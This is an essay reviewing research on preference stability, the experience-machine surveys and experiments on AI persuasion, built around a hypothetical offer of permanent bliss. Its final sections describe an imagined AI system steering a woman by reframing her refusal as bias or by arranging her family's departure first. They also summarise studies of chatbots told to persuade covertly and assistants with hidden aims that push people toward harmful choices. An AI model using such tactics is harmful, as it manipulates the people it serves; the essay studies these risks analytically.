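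When people can't try something, other information may take the place of experience. Schläpfer and Fischhoff (2010), in *When are preferences consistent?*, propose that people can have consistent preferences only if the task is familiar or offers a substitute for familiarity, such as a price in a competitive market or a recommendation from a trusted expert. Their later meta-analysis, *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias* (2012), supports this only indirectly. They found that familiarity and such cues help predict how much a hypothetical question biases people's stated values, which is a different problem from the influence of a description or an anchor.

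Familiarity may also protect people from anchors, as the UCLA researchers concluded after testing simple lotteries. But wine and chocolates are familiar too, and anchors strongly affected how much people would pay for them in the original experiment.

### Becoming consistent without becoming right

Practice doesn't always remove anomalies. Sugden and three colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis in the late 1990s and early 2000s and found that people often kept violating expected utility theory after repeated experience with real rewards. After one of these market experiments, on preference reversals, Sugden and his co-authors came to doubt that repeated markets generally reveal anomaly-free preferences, although two other teams had eliminated reversals in markets with harsh penalties.

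Practice can make people consistent without bringing them any closer to what they would want on reflection. Suppose a woman would value an hour of some entertainment at $4 after thinking carefully about it, but an arbitrary question leads her to price it at $10 at first. If each experience closes 30% of the remaining gap, her price after *n* experiences is 4 + 6 × 0.7ⁿ dollars, or about $5 after five. If experience closes none of the gap, she says $10 every time, which is perfectly consistent but still $6 too high.

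The effect of experience on the stability of preferences depends on whether it gives people information relevant to the choice or valuation they are making. In 2006, van de Kuilen and Wakker found that repeating choices between gambles reduced violations of expected utility theory only when people received feedback. In the unpleasant-sound experiment, whose results have been hard to reproduce, hearing the noise again reminded students how bad it was but didn't help them work out how many cents that was worth, so the anchor kept its influence.

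Ariely and colleagues mention an even more extreme case, which the economist Gary Becker described in 1962. Shoppers who picked at random from everything they could afford would still, on average, buy less of a product when its price rose, so their purchases would look sensible even though they had no preferences.

Convergence among people with different starting points is a better test of stable preferences than consistency. The students given different anchors did not converge. List's new traders came close, since they swapped at a rate near one half, as we would expect if the item they took home no longer depended on the one they had received.

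Researchers can also ask the same person both versions of a question. In 2015 emails that Sugden published, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described two informal observations of people who considered both versions. In one, people imagined arriving at a theatre and finding that they had lost either their ticket or cash of the same value. Those who considered the lost ticket first often decided not to buy another, then changed their minds when they considered the lost cash. Those who considered the lost cash first decided to buy a ticket, and decided the same for the lost ticket. Both orders led to the same answer, as Plott's hypothesis would predict.

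In the disease problem, people who saw that their answers conflicted were "dumbfounded", and neither answer felt truer to them than the other. They may have had no underlying preference to discover. The same could be true of someone torn between "freedom from suffering" and "the end of striving".

### A permanent choice made once

Experience seems to help under particular conditions, and permanent bliss meets few of them:

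| What helps | An ordinary choice | Permanent bliss |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A trader makes dozens of swaps | A person accepts once |
| Quick feedback | A listener hears the sound straight after choosing it | The feeling begins when the choice is already final |
| A chance to reverse | A trader who regrets a swap can trade again | She can't leave and wouldn't want to |
| Practice with trade-offs | A shopper compares several ovens | She can compare imaginary offers beforehand |
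| A substitute for familiarity | A shopper can rely on market prices or an expert | There is no market price, and the expert may be the system making the offer |

Imaginary comparisons are the only practice she can get without trying bliss. She could consider whether she would accept it if it meant feeling no grief at her brother's death, or if she could wait until her daughter had grown up. If Hoeffler and Ariely are right, such questions would make her choices more consistent but make her feel less certain. A system that treated confidence as a sign of a settled preference would then tend to give the most weight to people who had considered only the easy questions.

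Wrongly refusing celeriac can be a lifelong mistake, whereas one meal is enough to correct the mistake of accepting it. The reverse is true of permanent bliss, because wrongly accepting it is the mistake that can last a lifetime.

### A weekend of bliss

The system could let a person try bliss from Friday evening to Sunday night and decide later whether to make it permanent. The trial would give her feedback and a chance to say no. "Ten times better than the best day of your life" would then refer to something she remembered rather than just a number, and the wording of the offer should matter less, as the beef label did once people had tasted the beef.

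But she would learn about the feeling without learning much about what she would lose. She won't find out what it is like to be unable to grieve unless someone she loves dies that weekend, and she gives up little by putting her ambitions aside for two days. The trial therefore resembles an easy choice. Hoeffler and Ariely's students who began by hearing the sounds were confident at first and became less so as they faced trade-offs. She too might feel most confident on Monday morning, before she has considered what she would lose.

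Accepting the trial could also set a precedent for her, as a first answer did for the wine buyers. After agreeing to a weekend, she might agree to a month and then a year, because each step was much like the last. Permanent bliss would then seem like one more step, although it is the only one she couldn't reverse.

The system could reduce these problems by waiting until the feeling had worn off before asking her to make the hard comparisons. It could also test whether trials settle people's preferences by varying the opening description across many people and asking them all again a few weeks after their weekend. If those who had read "freedom from suffering" still accepted far more often than those who had read "the end of striving", the trial would not have removed the influence of the wording.

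If the two groups gave the same answers, the trial might have helped them discover a preference or given them a new one. Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish settling on a preference from acquiring a taste, as when people who start with sweet, light beers come to prefer bitter ones. To detect whether the weekend had changed what people wanted, the system would need a measure of what they wanted before it, which is hard to get if they had no settled preference then.

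## Offers of lasting simulated happiness

No one can yet offer people lasting simulated happiness, so the closest evidence about how they would respond comes from surveys about an imaginary machine. The philosopher Robert Nozick invented it in *The Experience Machine* (1974) to argue that people care about more than how their lives feel to them. Since 2010, other philosophers have presented more than a dozen versions of the machine to students and online workers, and the share who preferred the simulated life has ranged from 10% to 87%. Either small differences in wording strongly affect people's answers, or the versions offer them different things.

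### Nozick's machine

In Nozick's story, neuropsychologists can give a person any experience she wants by stimulating her brain while she floats in a tank. She might seem to write a great novel or make a friend. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, and when they end she comes out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next two years. In the tank, she believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay out to look after them.

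Nozick expected people to refuse and suggested three reasons. They want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, whereas someone floating in a tank is "an indeterminate blob". Many also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build.

Philosophers have used the machine to argue against hedonism about wellbeing, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. The argument goes like this:

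1. If hedonism were true, a lifetime in the machine would be better for a person than an ordinary life.
2. Most people who consider the machine would refuse it.
3. The best explanation is that they value something besides their experiences, such as contact with reality.
4. The best explanation of that is that contact with reality really is part of a good life.

Surveys can test the second and third steps. If people refuse mainly because they cling to whatever life they have, the third step fails.

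Nozick himself changed the offer. He added a "transformation machine" that would turn people into whoever they wanted to be, and a "result machine" that would produce any effect they wanted to have on the world. In 1989 he revised the original so that people plugged in for life. He also considered a machine that gave the same illusion to everyone a person cares about, which he found less objectionable but did not fully accept. Each of these machines supplies something the first one lacked, so they are new offers and not just new descriptions of the old one.

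In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tested the 1974 version of Nozick's thought experiment on first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who read it, 66 (84%) refused to connect.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of those who refused to plug in gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Weijers thought that another 10% had imagined things the story doesn't contain. He included people who called the machine "scary or unnatural", though Nozick himself gave its artificiality as a reason to refuse. Another 9% said that it would be depressing to come out every two years, which is a fair objection to the 1974 version but not to the later one.

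These misreadings can't account for most of the refusals. Excluding the 34% and the 10% leaves about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances, so roughly three quarters of the remaining students still turned the machine down.

### Telling people they are already inside

The legal scholar Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that philosophers should also ask whether people would leave the machine if they were already in it. The EA Forum's *Reversal test* notes that the psychologist Joshua Greene had the same idea independently. Both suspected that most people would choose neither to enter the machine nor to leave it if already inside.

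In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord turned this kind of comparison into a general method, which they called the reversal test. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent. The test is to ask her whether it would also be bad to make them less intelligent. If she says yes, she is claiming that people now have about the right amount of intelligence, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Unless she can explain why the current level is right, her answers probably reflect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good explanations, such as the disruption or risk that any change would bring.

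A life in the machine can't be made slightly more or less real, so the test has to switch which life the person already has. Nozick asks whether someone would leave her familiar, real life for a simulated one. The reversed question is whether she would leave a familiar, simulated life for a real one. Someone who cares only about reality would refuse to enter the machine but agree to leave it, while someone who cares only about keeping the life she knows would refuse both.

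De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, put the reversed question to students who, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, had never studied philosophy. He asked them to imagine that a man in a black jacket and sunglasses came to their door and explained that their whole life so far had been a computer program. Someone had connected them to an experience machine by mistake, and they could now leave or stay. The versions differed in what the man told them about their real life:

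| What students learned about their real life | Wanted to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Nothing | 54% |
| It is not at all like the life they have experienced | 41% |

The 13% figure is three of 24 students and applies only to the prison scenario. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as the result for the reversed question in general, which makes people seem far more attached to a simulated life than they were.

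De Brigard concluded that people are averse to giving up the life they have been experiencing, whether it is real or not. The Monaco result is his best evidence, because half of the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. He restated this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) and also considered risk aversion as a reason for refusing Nozick's machine.

With only about 24 students in each group, a result near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, so the last three figures in the table could all reflect the same underlying rate. Chance does not easily explain the large gap between prison and Monaco, but that gap is also the least surprising result.

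De Brigard didn't ask any of his students whether they would enter the machine. People usually compare his American students with Weijers's students in New Zealand, but Weijers says it's impossible to know how much of the gap in their answers comes from differences between the groups.

Rowland (2017) argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that if people overvalue whatever they already have, reversing the question replaces a bias towards reality with a bias towards simulation. We therefore can't infer from either answer what people would choose without the bias.

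### Choosing for a stranger called Boris

Weijers tried to weaken the bias in both directions by changing Nozick's story in stages. He first wrote a version in which the participant had already tried the machine, where life was enjoyable and unpredictable and still seemed to involve making decisions. He then asked other students what a stranger called Boris should do if he received the same offer. In the final version, Boris has just discovered that he has spent half his life in a machine. Nearly all his best experiences happened there, and nearly all his worst ones happened in reality. He must choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing.

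In this last version, 55% of 77 students thought Boris should choose the machine, compared with the 16% who would enter Nozick's. Each of the first two changes shifted the answers by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.008 and *p* = 0.015). Adding that Boris had already spent half his life in the machine, the change aimed most directly at the status quo, made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.457). In an earlier run, in 2011, the same change appeared to raise support for the machine from 48% of 93 students to 60% of 124, a borderline result (*p* = 0.051).

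People may judge more clearly when they choose for someone else, but they also know less about that person. A woman who considers the machine for herself thinks of her daughter, but she does not know whom Boris would leave behind. The instructions also asked students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and friends and to say only what would be best for him.

Rowland noticed that Boris also has much more fun in the machine. Someone can believe contact with reality is good for him and still think much more happiness is worth giving it up. Rowland calls this view "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism". De Brigard's results fit it, since many more people preferred the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

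To separate happiness from reality, Rowland gave 81 online workers a new version in which Boris would be equally happy in either life. This time 73 of them (90%) said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or assumed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious mistake. But Rowland had asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. If most participants had been indifferent, they should also have split about evenly between the two answers.

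A harder problem for Rowland is that Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, call this the "freebie problem". Suppose a woman is 99% sure that only happiness matters, but thinks that if she is wrong, contact with reality is worth ten points. The expected value of that contact is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points, which is tiny but enough to decide between two equally happy lives.

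Rowland's survey measures which way people lean when choosing reality requires no loss of happiness, but not how much happiness they would give up for it. In Weijers's survey, reality meant a much less enjoyable life, and 45% of his students still chose it for Boris. Both results can be right, because most people might prefer reality when they lose nothing by it, while fewer than half might choose it when it makes life much less enjoyable.

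### Who would be left outside

The philosopher Basil Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard had mistaken a reasonable attachment for a bias, because a person who leaves the machine loses everyone she has ever known. Smith's participants came from two countries and a range of backgrounds, unlike De Brigard's students. In one of Smith's versions, people would have to start a new life in reality and form new relationships, and 71% preferred to stay in the machine. In another, reality would contain copies of the people and places they knew. Weijers accepts, based on Smith's experiments, that lost relationships may have made status quo bias look considerably stronger than it is, but he thinks some bias remains.

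Weijers later tested the importance of relationships more directly in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). American online workers considered an offer of a permanent place in a machine that they had already tried. Life in it would be far more enjoyable than ordinary life and free of illness, with improved versions of their favourite people. Of 140 workers, 42% thought that they should accept. Another 101 read the same offer but were also told that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, and that the workers would have no further contact with them whether or not they accepted. Of this group, 68% thought that they should accept.

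It makes sense for this to change someone's answer, because in the second version her daughter has already gone and refusing would no longer keep them together. But she also learns that everyone she trusts has considered the same offer and accepted it. Some of the increase may come from this apparent recommendation rather than from the loss of company. A version in which her family had moved away for an unrelated reason would separate the two effects.

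Weijers also looked for differences between those who accepted and those who refused. In the first version, people who had recently felt depressed more often, or who were more interested in virtual reality, were less likely to refuse. Both links are tentative, because he tested many possible predictors without correcting for the number of tests, and neither link appeared in the second version. If the link with depression is real, it could mean that unhappy people have more to gain from the machine, or that depression makes them undervalue the life they have.

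Attachment to the people one knows doesn't fully explain why people stay in De Brigard's machine, since those people are simulations. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers suggests that people may value the experience of a relationship continuing, even if only one person in it is real. He asks readers to imagine that every other human has vanished and they can either stay in their familiar surroundings or plug in and seem to carry on with their old friends. He expects most people to plug in, though he gives no survey results for this scenario. If he is right, their choice supports the hedonist view that friends don't have to be real to make a life go well.

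### Replacing the machine with a pill

In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared responses to the machine with responses to a pill that people would take every day for the rest of their lives. The pill would do no lasting harm to their health, and nearly all their experiences would be pleasurable. In the study, 29% of people accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill.

Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill because they wanted a less artificial and disruptive offer. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, replies that the pill raises a different question, because someone who takes it stays in contact with reality, including her actual family and job, but her feelings no longer fit what happens to her. For example, she attends her brother's funeral and enjoys it.

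The pill is also a more familiar way of changing how people feel, and we can't tell from the survey how much that mattered. Researchers could find out by offering a pill that puts people into a lifelong dream, or a machine that lifts their mood while they go about their normal lives. If people preferred pills in both cases, familiarity would be part of the reason.

Of the two, the pill is more relevant to the bliss offer. A drug or brain stimulation could produce engineered bliss without any illusion, while a person kept living with her family. This would avoid much of what people dislike about Nozick's tank, though it would still leave her unable to grieve. About half of the people in the survey accepted a life quite like this.

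### New wording or a new offer

Two descriptions present the same offer only if accepting has the same consequences under both, and refusing does too. If either set of consequences differs, a change in people's answers isn't a framing effect, however similar the stories sound. Here are the variations sorted by that rule:

| Variation | Effect on answers | What changed besides the words | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
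| People start inside the machine, not outside | 84% refuse to enter, 54% would leave | The life and the people they know are now simulated | New offer |
| Real life is wealth in Monaco, not prison | Leaving rises from 13% to 50% | How good real life would be | New offer |
| Real life is unlike the life they know | Leaving falls from 54% to 41%, possibly by chance | They can no longer assume that it resembles their current life | New offer for anyone who had assumed it did |
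| They have tried the machine, and can stay for good | More accept | The length of stay and the evidence that the machine works | New offer |
| The same place goes to Boris | More accept | Who will live the life | Same terms, different person |
| Boris has already spent half his life inside | Support for the machine rises from 48% to 60% in 2011, no clear change in 2012 | His past, with a hint that his real life is going badly | Closest to a redescription |
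| Both lives are equally happy | Support for reality rises from 45% to 90% | The machine's advantage in happiness | New offer |
| A pill replaces the machine | Acceptance rises from 29% to 53% | She stays in the real world | New offer |
| Family and friends are in machines | Acceptance rises from 42% to 68% | Refusing no longer keeps them together | New offer |

None of these merely redescribes the same choice, so strictly speaking the surveys have not measured a framing effect. The largest shifts in answers follow changes that almost anyone would consider relevant, such as whether the alternative is a prison cell.

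A person with entirely stable preferences could give very different answers to these questions. Suppose a woman gives a life up to 10 points for happiness, 3 more if it is real, and 4 more if she stays with the people she knows:

| Offer | Simulated life | Real life | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 10 | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 | Reality |
| Enter after her family has done so | 10 | 6 + 3 = 9 | The machine |
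| Leave the machine for prison | 6 + 4 = 10 | 1 + 3 = 4 | The machine |
| Leave it for Monaco | 6 + 4 = 10 | 8 + 3 = 11 | Reality |
| Leave it for an ordinary new life | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 + 3 = 9 | The machine |
| Advise Boris, who is happier in the machine | 10 | 4 + 3 = 7 | The machine |
| Advise Boris, who is equally happy in both | 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Reality |

Her values stay the same each time she changes sides. The points are invented and show only that such answers can be consistent, not that anyone in the surveys reasoned this way. *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions and the bipartite characterization of well-being* (2018) similarly explains why people's answers diverge by treating them as calculations of what a person would gain and lose.

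The weakest part of this defence is the 4 points she gets for staying with simulated friends. If she values her friends because they are real people, she should lose those points when she learns that they aren't. Staying would then be worth 6 and an ordinary new life 9, so she should leave. Someone who refuses to enter because her friends would be fake needs to explain why she would also refuse to leave fake friends behind. She might say that she discovered what mattered to her only when she imagined losing them. That could answer the reversal test, but it also sounds as if she constructed the preference in response to the question.

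Researchers have to ask the same person about several versions of the offer to find out whether their answers are consistent. Guido Löhr did this in 2018 with philosophers and with people who had no philosophical training. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both groups gave inconsistent answers, and the philosophers were only slightly more consistent. Of those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others gave reasons that ignored or added to the terms of the story. One philosopher, for example, objected that his girlfriend would be sad.

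Löhr's results show that expertise does little to prevent inconsistent answers, but some of the inconsistency may be only apparent. A man who refuses the machine himself but recommends it to a stranger might be biased, or he might have a partner he doesn't want to leave. Researchers could count a change of answer as an error only if the versions of the scenario offered the same thing.

The best available estimate of how much the status quo alone influences answers comes from the story of Boris, who has spent half his life in the machine. It moved answers by 12 percentage points in one year and by no clear amount in the next. Variations that plainly changed the offer moved answers by 24 to 45 points. On this evidence, most of the movement is a reasonable response to different facts, and a smaller part is bias towards the current life. The estimate is rough because Boris's story also changed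 some facts and most of the comparisons are between different groups of people.

Wording may still affect how people respond to the experience machine. It mattered in the disease problem, where the facts stayed the same, and the machine is far less familiar than a choice between two health programmes. Philosophers wanted to know whether people value reality, so they had to change what was real in the scenario, and they have mostly not tested wording alone.

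A proper test of framing would keep every fact fixed. For example, researchers could describe a hypothetical machine that returns its user to her ordinary life every Sunday, telling some people that it offers six days of simulated happiness a week and others that it offers one day of real life a week. They could also tell half of each group that they may claim a place, and the other half that they have a place and may give it up. They would need about 270 people for each description they compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as that between 48% and 60%. This is over ten times as many as De Brigard had in each group.

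All of these studies asked about an imaginary choice, and a large survey would too. Smith doubts that surveys can test the machine at all, because nobody filling in a form can adopt the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. Buscicchi replies that people judge what is good for them more rationally when they are at a distance from the choice. That may be true when the aim is to evaluate hedonism, but a woman deciding about permanent bliss isn't at a distance, and she has no reason to follow the instruction to ignore her family.

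The surveys also date from 2010 to 2018. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the majority preference for reality may eventually disappear as virtual reality becomes more ordinary.

### Reversing the bliss offer

An AI system could use the reversal test on someone who had turned down permanent bliss. It might ask her, "If you had always felt like this, would you give it up to be able to grieve?" She would probably say no. The system could then point out that she had rejected the change both times, and suggest that only status quo bias was keeping her from accepting.

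Her two answers needn't conflict. In the reversed question she has always been blissful, so she has never sat with her brother in hospital or built a life around caring for anyone who could be hurt. In both cases, switching would mean giving up the only life she knows. The reversed question could still help her find out why she refused, as long as the system didn't treat one particular answer as proof of a mistake.

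A worry that counts as bias in a thought experiment can be good sense in real life, where being told that something is safe doesn't make it so. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, considers it irrational to worry that Nozick's machine might fail, because Nozick has ruled this out. But he adds that anyone offered the machine in real life could reasonably demand the strongest possible evidence that it was safe.

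The system could also influence her by changing her circumstances instead of its wording. If it approached her husband, her daughter and her closest friends first, and they accepted a form of bliss that took them out of her life, refusing would leave her alone. Every description it then gave her could be accurate and complete. She might accept for the same reason that more people did in the 2018 survey, and her answer would be a reasonable response to facts that the system had arranged.

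## Experiments in which AI systems steer or steady human choices

In the experiments so far, a researcher wrote two or three versions of an offer in advance, and everyone in a group saw the same one. An AI system can write a new version for each person and change it after every reply. Suppose it is talking to a woman who is considering permanent bliss. It could give her new information, such as that bliss would also end her back pain, or tailor the offer to her by mentioning her daughter. Only a third method, describing the same fact in a different way, can produce a framing effect. For example, the AI could tell her either that 80 of the 100 people who tried a weekend of bliss wanted another or that 20 did not.

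### A system that learned when to pay people

A system can also steer people without words. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had people choose between two squares on a screen 100 times. Some choices earned a smiley face, worth one cent. Before each turn, the system set whether each square would pay, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the whole game. Neither square was better, so people should have had no reason to favour one. The system's goal was to make them favour one square, the target.

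The researchers built it in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network on the choices of 484 earlier players, so that it could predict what a person would do next from what had happened to them so far.
2. They had a second network set the rewards for this simulated player over and over, and reinforced whatever led the simulated player to choose the target.
3. They had the second network set the rewards for 157 new players, while the first network tracked each player's choices and predicted the next one.

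The new players chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. In simulations, the system rewarded the target generously at first. Once the player had settled on it, the system used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to find them. A player who is 90% likely to pick the target has only a 10% chance of finding a reward behind the other square.

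The system needed a realistic model of people to do this. A version trained against a standard learning algorithm made the simulated human choose the target only 58% of the time. The method also works for kinder goals. In an investment game, the researchers trained one version to earn as much as possible and another to leave both sides with similar earnings, and both made progress towards their goals when playing against real people.

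Dezfouli and colleagues don't report whether players noticed the steering. It worked through the timing of rewards, without any description, and relied on 100 repetitions of the same choice. A person accepts permanent bliss only once, but a long conversation beforehand would give a system many smaller responses to learn from.

### Assistants with something to sell

More recent experiments use chatbots. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers made one book in five "sponsored" at random, so readers who were not influenced should have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some readers used a search engine, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models:

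| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

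The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across readers. Readers who noticed nothing score zero.

Changing the order of the books had little effect, and the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade made a far bigger difference. Chatbots told to persuade wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about the others, and often added caveats to the others. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had hedged more about the alternatives. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots picked their own tactics, but it suggests that the chatbots persuaded people partly by neglecting the other books. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

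Readers could then trade their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. The catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite books, so steered readers probably still got a good one, which may also have contributed to the result. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot.

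An earlier experiment shows how a chatbot can use a person's own taste to steer them. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) gave 528 people in Britain a hypothetical choice between two novels by Haruki Murakami. Participants first talked to an assistant instructed to favour one of the books without lying. In one conversation, the assistant was promoting the realistic novel, but the reader liked fantasy and crime, which suited the other book better. The assistant acknowledged this, then suggested that trying something new was exciting. When the reader agreed, it presented this openness as a reason to choose the realistic novel.

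Comparing the groups, Werner and colleagues estimated that 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other book. They had no neutral-assistant group, so they could not tell how far each version moved people from what they would otherwise have chosen. About 39% did not notice the steering, but it also worked on those who did. In the e-book experiment, only 22% of readers with the ordinary persuasive chatbot reported any bias. More people may have noticed in Werner and colleagues' study because the researchers told them that the assistant worked for a seller with favourites and offered a bonus for correctly guessing whether it had steered them.

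In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that tried to get people to choose something bad for them. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary problems, either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with either a neutral assistant or one with a hidden aim.

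In the emotional problems, people who talked to an assistant with a hidden aim switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases, compared with 13% for the neutral assistant. In the financial problems, the rate was about 60% with a hidden aim. Sabour and colleagues give the neutral rate as 28% in one place and 36% in another, but the gap is large either way. Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics barely changed how often people switched.

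The researchers didn't ask directly whether people suspected a hidden aim, but some people mentioned signs of one in open comments. In the financial problems, 13% did so after talking to the simpler assistant and 29% after talking to the one with the list of tactics. In the emotional problems, fewer than 10% did. Participants were deciding for an imaginary user whose needs the researchers had written, so they may have cared less about the outcome than they would in their own lives.

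The researchers in these experiments told the assistants what to promote, so the results measure how well a chatbot can steer people, not whether it would do so without such instructions.

### More facts or a more personal message

The shopping assistants could offer facts, emphasise some of them and adapt to each person in the same conversation. A much larger set of experiments separated some of these influences. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They compared people's later opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

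A chatbot moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. To test tailoring, they gave some chatbots information about the person, such as her initial opinion and her reasons for it, and sometimes her age and politics. Tailoring added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

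New information therefore mattered more than tailoring, at least for political opinions. An AI system that had talked with someone for years could tailor its message much more closely than these chatbots. It might draw on the fact that she had nursed her father through depression, which would probably matter more to a decision about bliss than her age or the party she votes for.

Persuasiveness seems to depend on the number of claims, whether or not they are accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

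Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people, and the control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54.

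The researchers then coached the debaters and limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, and its lead disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This doesn't fully isolate the effect of information, since the limit changed message length and speed too. However, people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by nearly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was.

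People would easily notice that a chatbot was arguing for a policy, but they were much worse at noticing when it said something false. The share of a chatbot's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that it had lied or made things up.

Accepting bliss is an action, though, and changing what people do seems to work differently from changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots encouraged 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required their name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, the chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

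In the second study, the strategy of giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 20.6 for escalating commitments and 23.7 for a combination of every strategy. Escalating commitments resembles offering someone a weekend of bliss, then a month, then a year. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A chatbot might therefore have its greatest effect on people who already liked the idea of bliss but would never have asked for it on their own.

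### Testing the wording alone

The experiments can be compared by what the researchers changed between groups:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Influence they isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | When each square paid, with the same total rewards | Timing of experiences |
| Salvi and colleagues, neutral chatbot | The order of the books, compared with random choice | Mainly order |
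| Salvi and colleagues, persuasive chatbots | Whether the chatbot tried to persuade | None, because facts, emphasis and tailoring varied together |
| Werner and colleagues | Which novel the assistant favoured | None, for the same reason |
| Sabour and colleagues | Whether the assistant had a hidden aim | None, although every assistant knew the person's personality scores |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | The strategy, and separately what the chatbot knew about the person | New information and tailoring |
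| Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters | The length and speed of the AI's messages | Mostly the amount of information |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | The persuasion strategy | New information, compared with other strategies |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of describing the same option in different but equivalent words, so none measures a framing effect in the strict sense. Even "moral reframing", one of the strategies in the experiments on 707 issues, does more than reword a policy. It connects the policy to values the listener already holds. Telling a patriotic person that clean energy would make her country stronger, for example, gives her a new reason to support it. Moral reframing also worked less well than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive.

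The results don't show that wording is unimportant. In the lung cancer and disease problems, people had only a few figures to consider, so changing the description changed much of what they saw. A chatbot that makes 37 claims in a conversation can influence people through the content of those claims as well as their wording. It may rely on describing the same facts in different words mainly when it has no more facts to add, or when it is allowed to state only approved ones.

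### Assistants that reduce bias

An AI system could also protect people from the influence of a question. The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural research to public policy, tested this with 3,793 British and American adults in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group had no AI, a second could click to ask a chatbot for help, a third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering, and a fourth had to consult a version that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers.

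The chatbot had the largest effects on people who had to consult the ordinary version:

| Test | Without AI | After consulting the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: extra share who kept a worse meeting room when they had already paid $300 for it, not $30 | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias: extra share who chose the less reliable route after one unlucky trip on the better one | 32 points | 10 points |
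| Anchoring: rise in the median estimate of daily American births when the anchor was 50,000, not 100 | about 24,000 | 2,000 or less |
| Decoy: fall in the share choosing a cheap subscription when a decoy appeared | 10 points | 30 points |

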